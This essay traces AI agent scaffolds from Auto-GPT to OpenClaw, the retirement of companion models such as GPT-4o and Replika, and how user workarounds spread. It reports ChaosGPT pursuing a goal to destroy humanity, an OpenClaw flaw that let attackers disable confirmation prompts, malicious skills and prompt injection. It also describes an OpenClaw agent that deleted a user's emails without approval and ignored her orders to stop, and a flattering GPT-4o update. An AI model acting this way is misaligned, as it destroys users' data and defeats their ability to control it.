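Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published Auto-GPT on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed a goal, and the program used the model to plan steps, search the web, write files and run code. The user had to approve each step unless they turned on a "continuous" setting.

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released BabyAGI within days of Auto-GPT. It was a script of under 200 lines that used separate model calls to carry out the first task on a list, propose new tasks based on the result, and reorder the list.

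Auto-GPT received more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within about a month, but it rarely finished anything substantial. Users found that it repeated searches, lost track of the goal or kept inventing subtasks. GPT-4's standard context window held 8,192 tokens, so the twenty-step job above would have overflowed it on the fifth call. The risk of error also adds up over a long job. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent cannot recover from a mistake, the chance of completing *k* steps is *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.95, an agent completes twenty steps about 36% of the time, and with *p* = 0.99 about 82%.

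In April 2023, an anonymous user gave ChaosGPT, a modified version of Auto-GPT, the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons on the web and posted on Twitter. At that stage, the agent's limited ability was a better safeguard than anything in the scaffold.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It soon became known as Clawdbot, a play on Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic objected, he renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and OpenClaw three days later. When he announced the OpenClaw name, he wrote that the project had over 100,000 GitHub stars and had drawn two million visitors in a week. Stars are more like bookmarks than installations, so they measure interest better than use. In mid-February, Steinberger joined OpenAI and said that a foundation would take over OpenClaw, which would remain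 open source.

Security problems followed almost at once. In late January the OpenClaw project fixed a flaw, listed as CVE-2026-25253, that could give an attacker control of a user's agent after a single click on a malicious link. The attacker could then switch off the agent's confirmation prompts. Around the same time, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach from the internet. The security company Koi examined 2,857 "skills", or add-on instructions and code, in OpenClaw's public directory and found that 341 were malicious.

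An agent that reads email and web pages is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text and the model follows them as if they came from the user. This is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw because the model receives trusted and untrusted text in the same input.

One of the best-known accidents involved no attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. It began deleting them anyway and kept going after she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer. By her account, the inbox was so large that the scaffold compressed the conversation to make room, and the compressed version left out her instruction to wait. The summaries Bing users pasted into new chats could lose details in the same way, but in this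 case the lost detail was a safety limit.

OpenClaw's scheduled wake-ups are no longer on by default. Its older documentation had heartbeats running by default, every 30 minutes for most users and every hour for those who connected through certain Anthropic logins. In the newer documentation, OpenClaw creates a "Proactive check" only when the user explicitly sets one up. Restarting the program doesn't create one, and a deleted check stays deleted.

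Other companies have built sandboxes, or isolated environments, for such agents. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox that blocks connections to unlisted sites until the operator approves them and lets the agent write files in only two directories. OpenAI's *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes a similar approach for agents the company runs itself, combining a sandbox with automatic review and a separate identity for each agent. NVIDIA is promoting its own product, but the design would limit the damage from a malicious skill whether or not the model recognizes it.

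### Better models or better scaffolds?

An Auto-GPT user from 2023 would have recognized OpenClaw's basic loop, but the parts around it had improved. Messaging apps gave people a convenient way to reach the agent, standard connectors replaced improvised tools, and the scaffold had rules, learned from experience, about when to skip a wake-up. Such rules are now common. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the documentation for the rival Hermes Agent, describes a second check just before the model runs, which prevents an old instruction from firing in a conversation that has replaced the original one.

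The models had changed far more. By late 2025, developers were training them specifically to call tools and detect failed steps, and context windows were many times larger. Error recovery matters a great deal here because the *pᵏ* calculation assumes there is none.

A clean test of whether models or scaffolds mattered more would be to run Auto-GPT's original code on a current model and OpenClaw on GPT-4. The closest evidence is mixed. Fable 5's Pokémon run supports better models as the explanation, while GPT-5.6 Sol's jump on ARC-AGI-3 supports better scaffolds. Better models probably explain most of the difference between Auto-GPT, which got lost after a few steps, and OpenClaw, which people trusted with their inboxes. Better scaffolds then made OpenClaw convenient enough to leave running.

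If that is right, a developer can make a workaround effective by releasing a new model. A scaffold that fails with this year's model may succeed, unchanged, once the developer sells access to the next one through the API.

### Withheld or not yet built?

No company had a reliable agent to withhold in 2023, so Auto-GPT was not a way around a limit on ChatGPT. OpenAI sold the API access that Auto-GPT needed, and Richards and Nakajima were trying out a product idea before AI companies had made it work.

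Much the same was true of unprompted action two years later. ChatGPT had let paying users schedule prompts since January 2025, so it could already run them on a timer. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could use websites and connected apps. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said that the user still initiated every agent task, and that in future the agent should also do things "without you having to even ask". She presented this as the next thing to build and didn't mention a safety reason for its absence.

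OpenAI deliberately restricted how much ChatGPT agent could do unsupervised. The agent asked for confirmation before certain actions and required the user to watch during sensitive tasks, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* reports that Altman advised against using it for important tasks or with a lot of personal information, because the safeguards could not cover every risk.

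Cost was a third reason for withholding. When OpenAI launched its always-on agents, Dots, in September 2026, it offered them to individuals only on the Pro plan. Altman told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people used it. The $144 a month calculated above makes the explanation about computing power plausible.

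OpenClaw therefore gave users an agent that could start work by itself before OpenAI sold one to consumers, which was mostly a difference in timing. It also let them have the agent read their email and run commands unsupervised, which OpenAI had deliberately restricted. Only this second capability worked around a safety limit, and it was how most of the accidents and attacks caused damage.

### Limits in code and limits in instructions

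The instruction Summer Yue's agent lost was text in a context window. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined how common such limits are in open-source agents. They chose twelve contrasting projects from 93 eligible ones: four AI companions, four assistants (including OpenClaw), one system designed for both purposes, and three add-on components. They read the source code, prompts and settings but did not run the systems.

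Companions and assistants use the same mechanisms for different purposes. Both wake the model while the user is away. Sentient, an assistant, uses the time to merge duplicate records and resolve contradictions in what it has stored about the user. The companion pulse lets the model choose between exploring, creating, contacting the user and resting. It saves a short note about the interval even if the model rests, so that it can tell the user on their return how it spent the time.

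The two groups also differ in what they store and when they contact the user. GAIA, an assistant, has its model treat only the user's own statements as evidence about the user. Miru, a companion, keeps the model's impressions, which the user never confirmed and which may be wrong. Miru's prompt treats a long absence as a possible sign of coldness and silence as a reason to send a light greeting. GAIA contacts the user only about reminders and tasks it is tracking.

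The most important difference for deployment limits is whether a system enforces a limit in code, which runs regardless of what the model writes, or only instructs the model to follow it. Both groups include systems of each kind.

| System | Limit on unrequested contact | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Miru (companion) | No message if the user was recently active | Code |
| Sentient (assistant) | Notifications wait until quiet hours end | Code |
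| N.E.K.O (companion) | No contact after a goodbye; a longer wait after a declined game | Code |
| Leon (assistant) | Fewer similar suggestions after a refusal | Code, once a model has judged that the user refused |
| GAIA (assistant) | No repeat of a declined offer | Instruction only |
| dylan-heartbeat (companion add-on) | No message if the model writes a special marker | The model's choice; anything else goes to the user's phone |

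An unwanted message looks the same to the user in all three systems, but its cause differs. In Sentient, the developer's checks missed a case, while in GAIA, the model may have failed to follow its prompt. In dylan-heartbeat, the system may be working as designed, since it sends a message unless the right marker is present.

Feng and colleagues conclude that whether a limit holds depends on whether code or a prompt enforces it. They show where the limits are enforced, but because they didn't run the software, they don't show how often a model ignores a prompt or how often the code has bugs. Current models may follow GAIA's instruction nearly every time. Code can fail too, as CVE-2026-25253 showed, and Leon's firm rule depends on a model's guess about whether "maybe later" was a refusal. Still, a developer can test a rule in code and know that a long conversation will not weaken it, which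 nobody can promise about an instruction in a prompt.

In the second half of the study, the researchers interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions on models such as Claude and ChatGPT. All ten kept their own memory or identity files, nine had given the agent a way to message them first, and seven used scheduled wake-ups. Of the six who had no programming experience before they started, five used wake-ups. Lack of technical skill is apparently no longer much of an obstacle for people who are motivated enough.

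The builders understood that timers woke their agents, but still felt that the agents made choices of their own. One had mentioned in passing her regret about a school she never attended. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched for the school's website, which moved her. She said she had programmed the waking, but "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". Another builder deleted much of her system prompt because her agent described it as too controlling. Users who see an agent this way may be reluctant to restrict it, and may even loosen a limit at its request.

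Most of the limits users set themselves were informal. One woman rarely interfered with what her agent wrote until it disclosed her occupation in a forum post. She asked it to delete and revise the post, and afterwards it generally consulted her, though nothing forced it to. Another required confirmation before her agent paid for takeout. A third gave her agent access to her computer and did not restrict it to reading until it had changed files and broken its own messaging connection. The researchers recommend that frameworks provide such controls from the start, including read-only modes, confirmation for individual actions, and a default of sending nothing unless the model decides to.

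These interviews can't show how typical these experiences are. All ten participants were women aged 19 to 37 recruited through one social media platform, and nine described their agents as romantic partners. The researchers chose them because their posts indicated that they had built something, so people who tried and gave up are missing. The researchers also didn't verify how participants described their setups. The twelve repositories are a deliberate selection too, and commercial companies may work differently.

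### Official agents: Dots and Muse

Companies first sold scheduled agents mainly to programmers and businesses. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes saved Claude Code jobs that start on a schedule or when something changes in a code repository, and run on Anthropic's servers even when the user's laptop is closed. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces scheduled runs for agents that businesses build on its platform. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists schedules and triggers among the data that OpenAI's business agents store.

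OpenAI brought the idea to consumers on September 29, 2026, with dots, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that they run on GPT-6 Astra and handle jobs such as scheduling, travel and budgeting. On December 2, OpenAI added them to the $20 Plus plan at no extra charge, which it attributed to efficiency gains, according to Ortiz. Until then, a personal Dot had required a Pro subscription, which started at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

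Dots act without being prompted, which hobbyists had already built agents to do. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks earlier is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy and prepares a refund request. The Dot starts the request only after the user approves.

That approval is one of several safeguards. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each Dot has its own computer and works only in the apps the user connects. Users decide what it may do by itself and can add custom rules. A separate check takes place before it acts. In the US, users approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI had already made a similar choice for apps that business customers connect to ChatGPT. OpenAI's release notes *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* (2026) say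 that, by default, ChatGPT reads from these apps freely but asks before an action that could have important outside effects, reveal sensitive information or be hard to undo.

These safeguards are only as strong as whatever enforces them, by the standard of Feng and colleagues. Giving the Dot its own computer keeps it away from the user's files even if the model misbehaves, which would have protected the woman whose agent broke its messaging connection. A block on payments without the user's approval is similarly firm. A custom rule is weaker if it reaches the model only as text. A separate check is also weaker if it relies on another model's judgment, though an attacker would then have to fool two models.

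Meta launched its own personal agent, Muse, at about the same time. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. An agent that starts work by itself is thus an ordinary consumer product, and people no longer need a scaffold to get one. OpenClaw still lets users choose the model and decide how much supervision the agent gets, including none.

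## Retired models and removed personalities

A scaffold can give almost any model a memory and a timer, but it can't easily reproduce how a particular model talks. When a company withdraws a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner, the way it talked is often what those users most want back.

### Replika

Replika is a companion app made by the San Francisco company Luka. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The same month, Luka removed erotic role-play from the app. The characters kept their names and faces, but users found them "cold" and "lobotomized", according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026).

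In late March, Luka let only users who had joined before February 1 switch back to the January version. Luka could do this because it still had the old version on its servers. Users had no copy, so without Luka's help they could only describe their character to another service and hope the result was similar.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied how people react to such endings, using 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions. They used GPT-5-mini to find posts that discussed an ending, then analyzed candidates by hand. People who believed the change was reversible tended to get stuck in "fixing cycles", while people who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. The posts can't establish that hope caused the distress, but a partial restoration like Replika's gives users a good reason to keep trying.

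### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many users found it unusually warm. In April 2025, an update made it so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. On August 8, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the API still offered GPT-4o. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) thought there might be "a small but determined rush" to outside chat services that used it. OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days of removing it, so most people had little reason to join one of those services yet. Altman said the company would watch how many people used GPT-4o before deciding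 when to retire it.

OpenAI's next restriction left GPT-4o available to subscribers but limited its use in sensitive conversations. On September 2, the company announced a router that would send some of these conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. On September 27, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a chat about sensitive or emotional topics. For people who valued GPT-4o mainly as a confidant, the router removed much of what the August reversal had restored.

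Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and plaintiffs filed seven more suits in November, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, recounts the suits and the campaign to save the model up to October 2026.

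### OpenAI's reasons and the 0.1% figure

In January, OpenAI gave three reasons for retiring GPT-4o. Newer models had improved in personality and creative work, and users could now adjust how warm those models sounded. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would also let the company concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI didn't cite safety or the lawsuits as a reason in the announcement.

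Safety may still well have played a part. Wu notes that OpenAI had earlier listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. But if OpenAI retired the model to protect people from it, selling it through the API for another eleven months made that protection much weaker. Those sales were compatible with simplifying ChatGPT, if that was the main aim, and they brought in revenue.

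Published counts of GPT-4o's remaining users are outside estimates, and they differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, arrived at about 100,000 by applying the 0.1% to an estimated 100 million daily users. Nastia's *Best ChatGPT 4o Alternative*, marketing for a companion app aimed at former GPT-4o users, gives a figure of 800,000. That equals 0.1% of 800 million weekly users, so the two figures may differ only because one starts from daily users and the other from weekly users.

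The 0.1% figure probably understates how popular GPT-4o was with people who could choose it. According to a petition quoted by 量子位, free users couldn't select the model, and ChatGPT kept moving paying users to GPT-5 unless they manually switched back. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

### The API shut-off dates

GPT-4o was several models under one name, and OpenAI has been retiring them one at a time. The dates below come from OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and from two versions of its list of API retirements, *Deprecations* and the November 2026 update. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, and a Custom GPT is a copy of ChatGPT that a customer has set up with their own instructions.

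| Version or route | Last day or shutdown date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chats | February 13, 2026 |
| API, "chatgpt-4o-latest" | February 17, 2026 |
| Custom GPTs of business, enterprise and education customers | April 3, 2026 |
| API, snapshot of May 2024 | October 23, 2026 |
| API, snapshots of August and November 2024 | January 14, 2027 |

The February 17 date matters most to anyone trying to recover the model they knew, because by then, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, the newest version on sale was the one from November 2024. In March 2025, OpenAI had said that chatgpt-4o-latest was the version then running in ChatGPT and that it planned to release a dated snapshot with the same improvements. Wu found that it never did. Someone who had grown attached to GPT-4o in the summer of 2025 could therefore get only an older version.

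OpenAI announced the January 2027 shutdown on October 14, 2026, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule, and it gave six months for GPT-5. OpenAI lists the dates without explaining the shorter notice. It says some developers may be able to get dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they have to arrange it through its sales team, so this option is unlikely to help someone who misses a companion.

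### What each method can restore

The closest substitute was GPT-4o itself, through the API. Days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were using the API to set up their own version on their computers. The model still ran on OpenAI's servers, and only the chat program was the user's own. API access restored the style that training had given that snapshot, but not ChatGPT's hidden instructions or its memory of the user, although external memory could replace some of that memory. It also bypassed ChatGPT's router, so emotional conversations stayed with GPT-4o.

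Paid services such as just4o.chat and gpt4oll spare customers the setup. gpt4oll charges $4 a month to people who bring their own OpenAI API key and pay OpenAI separately for usage, and $28 for its highest plan. These services add a second company that can fail and that may handle very intimate conversations. They also can't outlast the API they depend on, so after January 14 each will have to close, arrange special access or offer a different model on the same page.

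Users can also move the character to a different model. They give the new model instructions describing the character's name, manner and backstory, and add chat logs or a summary of them as memory. This can restore facts, shared history and any habit the user has noticed and can describe. It works less well for timing, humor or how the character responds to a vague complaint, because these come largely from the original model's weights and few people could describe them in a prompt.

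A user can go further and train another model on saved GPT-4o conversations. The training software adjusts the new model's weights to make GPT-4o's actual replies more probable when the model is given the same messages. The model may then pick up GPT-4o's rhythm and emoji without a long prompt. But it learns only from the situations in the saved conversations. If these are mostly bedtime chats, they contain little about how GPT-4o would respond to a medical scare, so in that situation the new model will mostly follow its earlier training.

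OpenAI is closing this route on its own platform. Since May 2026, organizations that had never trained a custom model there can't start, and from January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to train one. Custom versions of GPT-4o stop working when the original does. An imitation built on an open-weight model works for as long as the user keeps the file and a machine that can run it.

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examines how people with AI partners cope with changes like these. It draws on 41,867 posts and comments from one Reddit community, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews, all collected between October and December 2025. Participants said that model changes and new guardrails disrupted their relationships more than the opinions of friends or the public did. To recover a companion, some wrote instructions for its behavior and others moved it to another company's platform.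 The study sampled people who were still active in companion communities, so it probably misses many who gave up.

Whether people try to move a companion to another service seems to depend on what they think the companion is. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, some users felt that their character was portable and tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while others felt that it belonged to that app and mourned its death. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarizes this research by the communication scholar Jaime Banks.

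### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many Keep4o supporters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by comparing GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to the chatbot. Each model received the same user messages five times, which produced 2,100 replies in total. A language model then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures.

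| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance (p = 0.115). The other two rows show real changes. The newer models were better at detecting that someone was in danger, but they gave more advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation with a minor who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored 3.6 on crisis detection during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the panic-attack scenario, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

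Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in safety behavior for a loss of empathy. That goes further than their data, because no users rated the replies. All three models averaged close to 9 for empathy, so the scale had little room to separate them. Paying GPT-4o users moved to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, but the study tested GPT-5-mini, one of the smaller models of its generation. The scripted user also couldn't react to a reply that felt wrong, and the models didn't have months of shared history to draw on.

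The result is more convincing as evidence about crises. A user who calls GPT-4o through the API probably gets its weaker crisis detection along with its style. Someone who instructs a newer model to talk like GPT-4o might keep the newer model's better detection, unless the instructions suppress it. Nobody seems to have tested a newer model with the old style, though it may be the most useful option for a person who misses that style.

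### What Keep4o supporters asked for

Lai studied the first removal, using 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts published on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers coded every post by hand and agreed closely. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described dependence on it for work, and 6% did both. Lai found that protests about rights tended to appear together with complaints about losing the choice of model. Lai argues that the forced change turned private grievances into a movement, but the data show only an association, not that the change caused the movement.

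Wu covered a much longer period, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, published between August 2025 and March 2026 in 38 languages. Wu defined the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, for the main coding. The model classified 57,419 posts as clear enough to code and gave each at most one main theme. Only 1,331 of these, or 2.32%, were mainly about alternatives such as the API or another company's model. Among the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent.

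The 2.32% is a share of posts, not of users who tried a workaround, and the average account wrote almost ten posts. A post that praised GPT-4o's warmth and mentioned the API in passing would normally count under another theme. People who still wanted OpenAI to change its mind also had more reason to use the hashtag than those happily settled on another service.

A survey published by the campaign had 645 respondents, who answered before the final retirement (#Keep4o Community, 2026). Of those with disabilities or other conditions, 90% had looked for an alternative, and 95% of the people who tried one said it couldn't replace GPT-4o. The campaign was using the survey to argue for restoring the model, and people who had found a good substitute were probably less likely to take part. Still, the contrast with 2.32% shows that many people may try alternatives without making them the subject of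 their posts.

The campaign's document can also be used to check the machine coding. It describes a corpus with the same number of posts and the same dates as Wu's, so the two are almost certainly the same. The document reports 2,551 posts saying that substitutes had failed, whereas Wu found 6,448 that cited the lack of an equivalent. The categories may have differed, and Wu ran a second pass to catch missed cases. Because the counts can more than double with the coding scheme, they are only a rough guide.

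Petitions suggest that most supporters wanted the product back more than they wanted to run the model themselves. A petition asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures by October 11, 2026, according to 量子位. Another, asking OpenAI to release the weights for noncommercial research, had 472. The first petition started ten months earlier, but that can hardly explain a fiftyfold difference.

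In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version under a license that would let anyone use them. It argued that OpenAI had rated the model low-risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy in its 2024 safety assessment. But OpenAI rated persuasion as medium in the same assessment, and none of these categories measures whether lonely people come to depend on a model. Publishing the weights would give supporters a lasting version of the model they missed, but OpenAI could never correct or withdraw it.

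### China's rules on human-like AI

In China, users lost their companions as a new regulation took effect. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, gives the starting date as July 15, 2026. The rules apply to AI services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They bar platforms from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

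On the same day, at least two major chatbot platforms removed the human-like characters their users had made, including those made by adults. The rules don't ban romantic companions for adults, but they do forbid services from pleasing users excessively or inducing emotional dependence. Removing all of these characters is the simplest way to be sure of complying, which may be why the platforms did it, though they did not respond publicly to the complaints. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"; 姜, 2026) describes what happened next, based on interviews with more than ten users.

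The platform one of them used announced the removal around July 3. It offered no bulk export and suggested that users take screenshots or select messages by hand and import them into a separate app. A woman the article calls Yezi, whose character imitated a former boyfriend, paid to have 35,000 messages extracted, condensed them into a few thousand characters of core memories, and connected a model to a popular role-play program. The move took a few days. She was happy with the new character, although it no longer had any sense of time, so it couldn't tell her to go to bed, and it talked only about whatever she brought up.

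A graduate student called Xiaojing, who had talked to her character for 673 days, had less luck. Another user had created the character, so she couldn't transfer any of the chat records. She rebuilt its personality by hand in a different app, but its replies were incoherent and she gave up. Others never tried, including one young man who kept no records because he thought neither the memories nor the voice could be copied.

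GPT-4o's users lost the model's way of responding but kept their old conversations, which ChatGPT moved to newer models. The Chinese platforms deleted the characters, and users had to save the logs before the deadline. Good logs and a detailed description are therefore more useful in the Chinese case, particularly if the user can find the same underlying model elsewhere. Xiaojing had neither the logs nor, apparently, a model that suited the character.

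Some of the help came from other users. Three days before the deadline, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University who leads a team working on AI and emotion, published his export project for free. More than 200 people bookmarked the instructions and dozens wrote that their companions were back, though people whose attempts failed may not have commented. Some users put their logs into programs on their own computers, where no platform can delete them, but the company hosting the model can still retire it unless the model also runs on the user's computer.

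## How workarounds spread

Most workarounds spread similarly. A few people find a method, someone turns it into a program or guide, and a larger group uses it without having to work out the method themselves. For example, more than 200 people bookmarked Xue Hanlin's instructions for exporting a companion's chat logs. When the product changes, somebody has to repair the workaround.

### Finders, packagers and maintainers

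*Free Innovation* (von Hippel, 2017) describes NightScout, a system for monitoring diabetic children from a distance. John Costik, a software engineer at a supermarket chain, had bought a Dexcom blood-sugar sensor for his four-year-old son. The sensor sent its readings only to a nearby receiver, so Costik couldn't see them from work. He wrote software that uploaded them through a $4 cable and an Android phone, and posted a picture on Twitter.

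Other engineers saw Costik's work. One of them, Lane Desborough, had built a home display for his own son's readings, and the group combined it with Costik's software. Jason Adams, a business executive who had never thought of himself as a hacker, started a Facebook group for users, which grew to more than 6,800 members. The engineers kept fixing bugs and added features such as text-message alarms.

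Costik didn't wait for Dexcom because he knew exactly what he needed and would benefit at once. Von Hippel argues in *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) that this is typical. Manufacturers design for large groups of customers, so people with unusual needs are often dissatisfied. Their knowledge of those needs is also what he calls "sticky", meaning that it is hard to pass on to anyone else. The people most likely to innovate are "lead users", who encounter a need before most of the market does and expect to gain a lot from meeting it. The hobbyists who built always-on agents before OpenAI sold them fit this description well.

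Lead users often give their work away because it is hard to keep secret and troublesome to sell, while sharing it can bring improvements from other people and a good reputation. Many also enjoy the work. Not every member of a community has to behave this way. *Open source projects as horizontal innovation networks* (von Hippel, 2002) lists conditions for these communities, including that at least some users have a reason to innovate and at least some have a reason to share.

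Most user innovations never spread beyond their inventors. In the six national surveys that von Hippel reports, between 5% and 21% did. Many were useful only to their inventors, but in Finland more than three-quarters of people who thought their invention would be valuable to many others had not shown it to anyone to help it spread. Communities seem to help innovations spread. In a Japanese study, other people adopted 48.5% of the innovations from members of collaborative communities and 13.3% of the rest. Part of that gap is probably because communities form around problems that many people share.

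### When a workaround survives

Von Hippel gives a simple condition for when innovating is worthwhile. The value to the innovator, *v*, must exceed the sum of four costs:

$$v > d + c + u + t$$

Here *d* is the cost of design, *c* the cost of communicating with collaborators and adopters, *u* the cost of producing copies, and *t* the cost of arranging sales and property rights. For free software, *u* and *t* are close to zero. A workaround for a hosted product also has a repair cost, because the developer can change the product at any time.

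Suppose a memory scaffold takes 100 hours to build and one hour to install, and each user considers it worth two hours of effort a month. If 1,000 people use it for a year, they gain 24,000 hours' worth of benefit for 1,100 hours of building and installing. If each breaking change to the product takes 12 hours to repair, even monthly repairs add only 144 hours a year, which is trivial for the group as a whole.

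One maintainer normally does the repairs for all the users. In return, the maintainer gets to use the scaffold, enjoys the work, and perhaps receives some gratitude. If these rewards are worth seven hours of work a month to the maintainer, the scaffold's survival depends on whether the product changes rarely enough for the repairs to fit within that time.

| Breaking changes | Repair work per month | One maintainer, reward worth 7 hours | Ten users sharing repairs, reward worth 2 hours each |
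|---|---|---|---|
| One every two months | 6 hours | Survives | Survives (0.6 hours each) |
| One a month | 12 hours | Dies | Survives (1.2 hours each) |
| Two a month | 24 hours | Dies | Dies (2.4 hours each) |

With one breaking change a month, the maintainer quits, and 1,000 people lose a benefit worth 2,000 hours a month because nobody does the 12 hours of work needed to keep it. Ten volunteers could maintain the scaffold instead, but they would have to find each other and coordinate, and each would be tempted to leave the work to the others. A fee of $1 a month per user would also work, since it would pay the maintainer $1,000 for those 12 hours. The paid GPT-4o services described earlier are a version of this solution.

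A developer can end a workaround by breaking it often enough that nobody wants to repair it, even without blocking it permanently. This is easiest when the workaround depends on details of the app that no business customer relies on. It is much harder when the workaround uses the API, because paying customers need a stable interface, and a hobbyist's scaffold gets the same stability and notice of retirements.

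### The darknet argument

The best-known case that technical limits fail comes from a dispute about music and films. In 2002, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, examined the networks through which people shared copyrighted files. All four were at Microsoft, which had an interest in copy protection, yet they concluded that such networks would survive. Their argument had three assumptions:

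1. Some users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form that permits copying.
2. Users will copy it if copying is possible and interesting.
3. Fast connections link the users.

If all three hold, copy protection has to fail only once. An expert removes it from one copy, and everyone else can download the result without any skill. The methods spread too. After programmers broke the encryption on DVDs, people passed the code around on websites, in newsgroups and even on T-shirts. Biddle and colleagues called a system "break-once, break everywhere" if people can use what they learn from breaking one copy to break the others.

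The assumption about leaks holds only partly for hosted AI. Unless someone steals a hosted model's weights, users have no model file to share. They can freely copy scaffolds, instructions and guides, but these contain none of the model's ability. Unlike a copied film, a copied scaffold has to call an AI company's server for every reply.

Biddle and colleagues listed five things a sharing network needs: a way to put works in, a way to transmit them, devices to play them on, a search function and storage. When people share scaffolds, the model corresponds to the playing device, and the developer owns it. The paper dismissed proposals to make players detect and refuse unauthorized copies, partly because people could replace the software on their own computers. AI users can't replace the software on OpenAI's servers. But the paper also objected that customers prefer devices without such restrictions,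 and this still applies because AI users can switch to a competitor's model or an open-weight one.

Pay television is a closer parallel than DVDs, because the broadcaster keeps supplying the service. Satellite companies sent one encrypted signal to millions of homes, and a subscriber could pass the key to other people, so the companies changed the keys every few seconds. According to Biddle and colleagues, a company's exposure grew with the number of customers who shared a key. An AI developer is in a better position because it serves each API customer separately and can cut off one account without affecting the others. But most people who use scaffolds pay for their own access, so the developer often has no stolen key to cancel.

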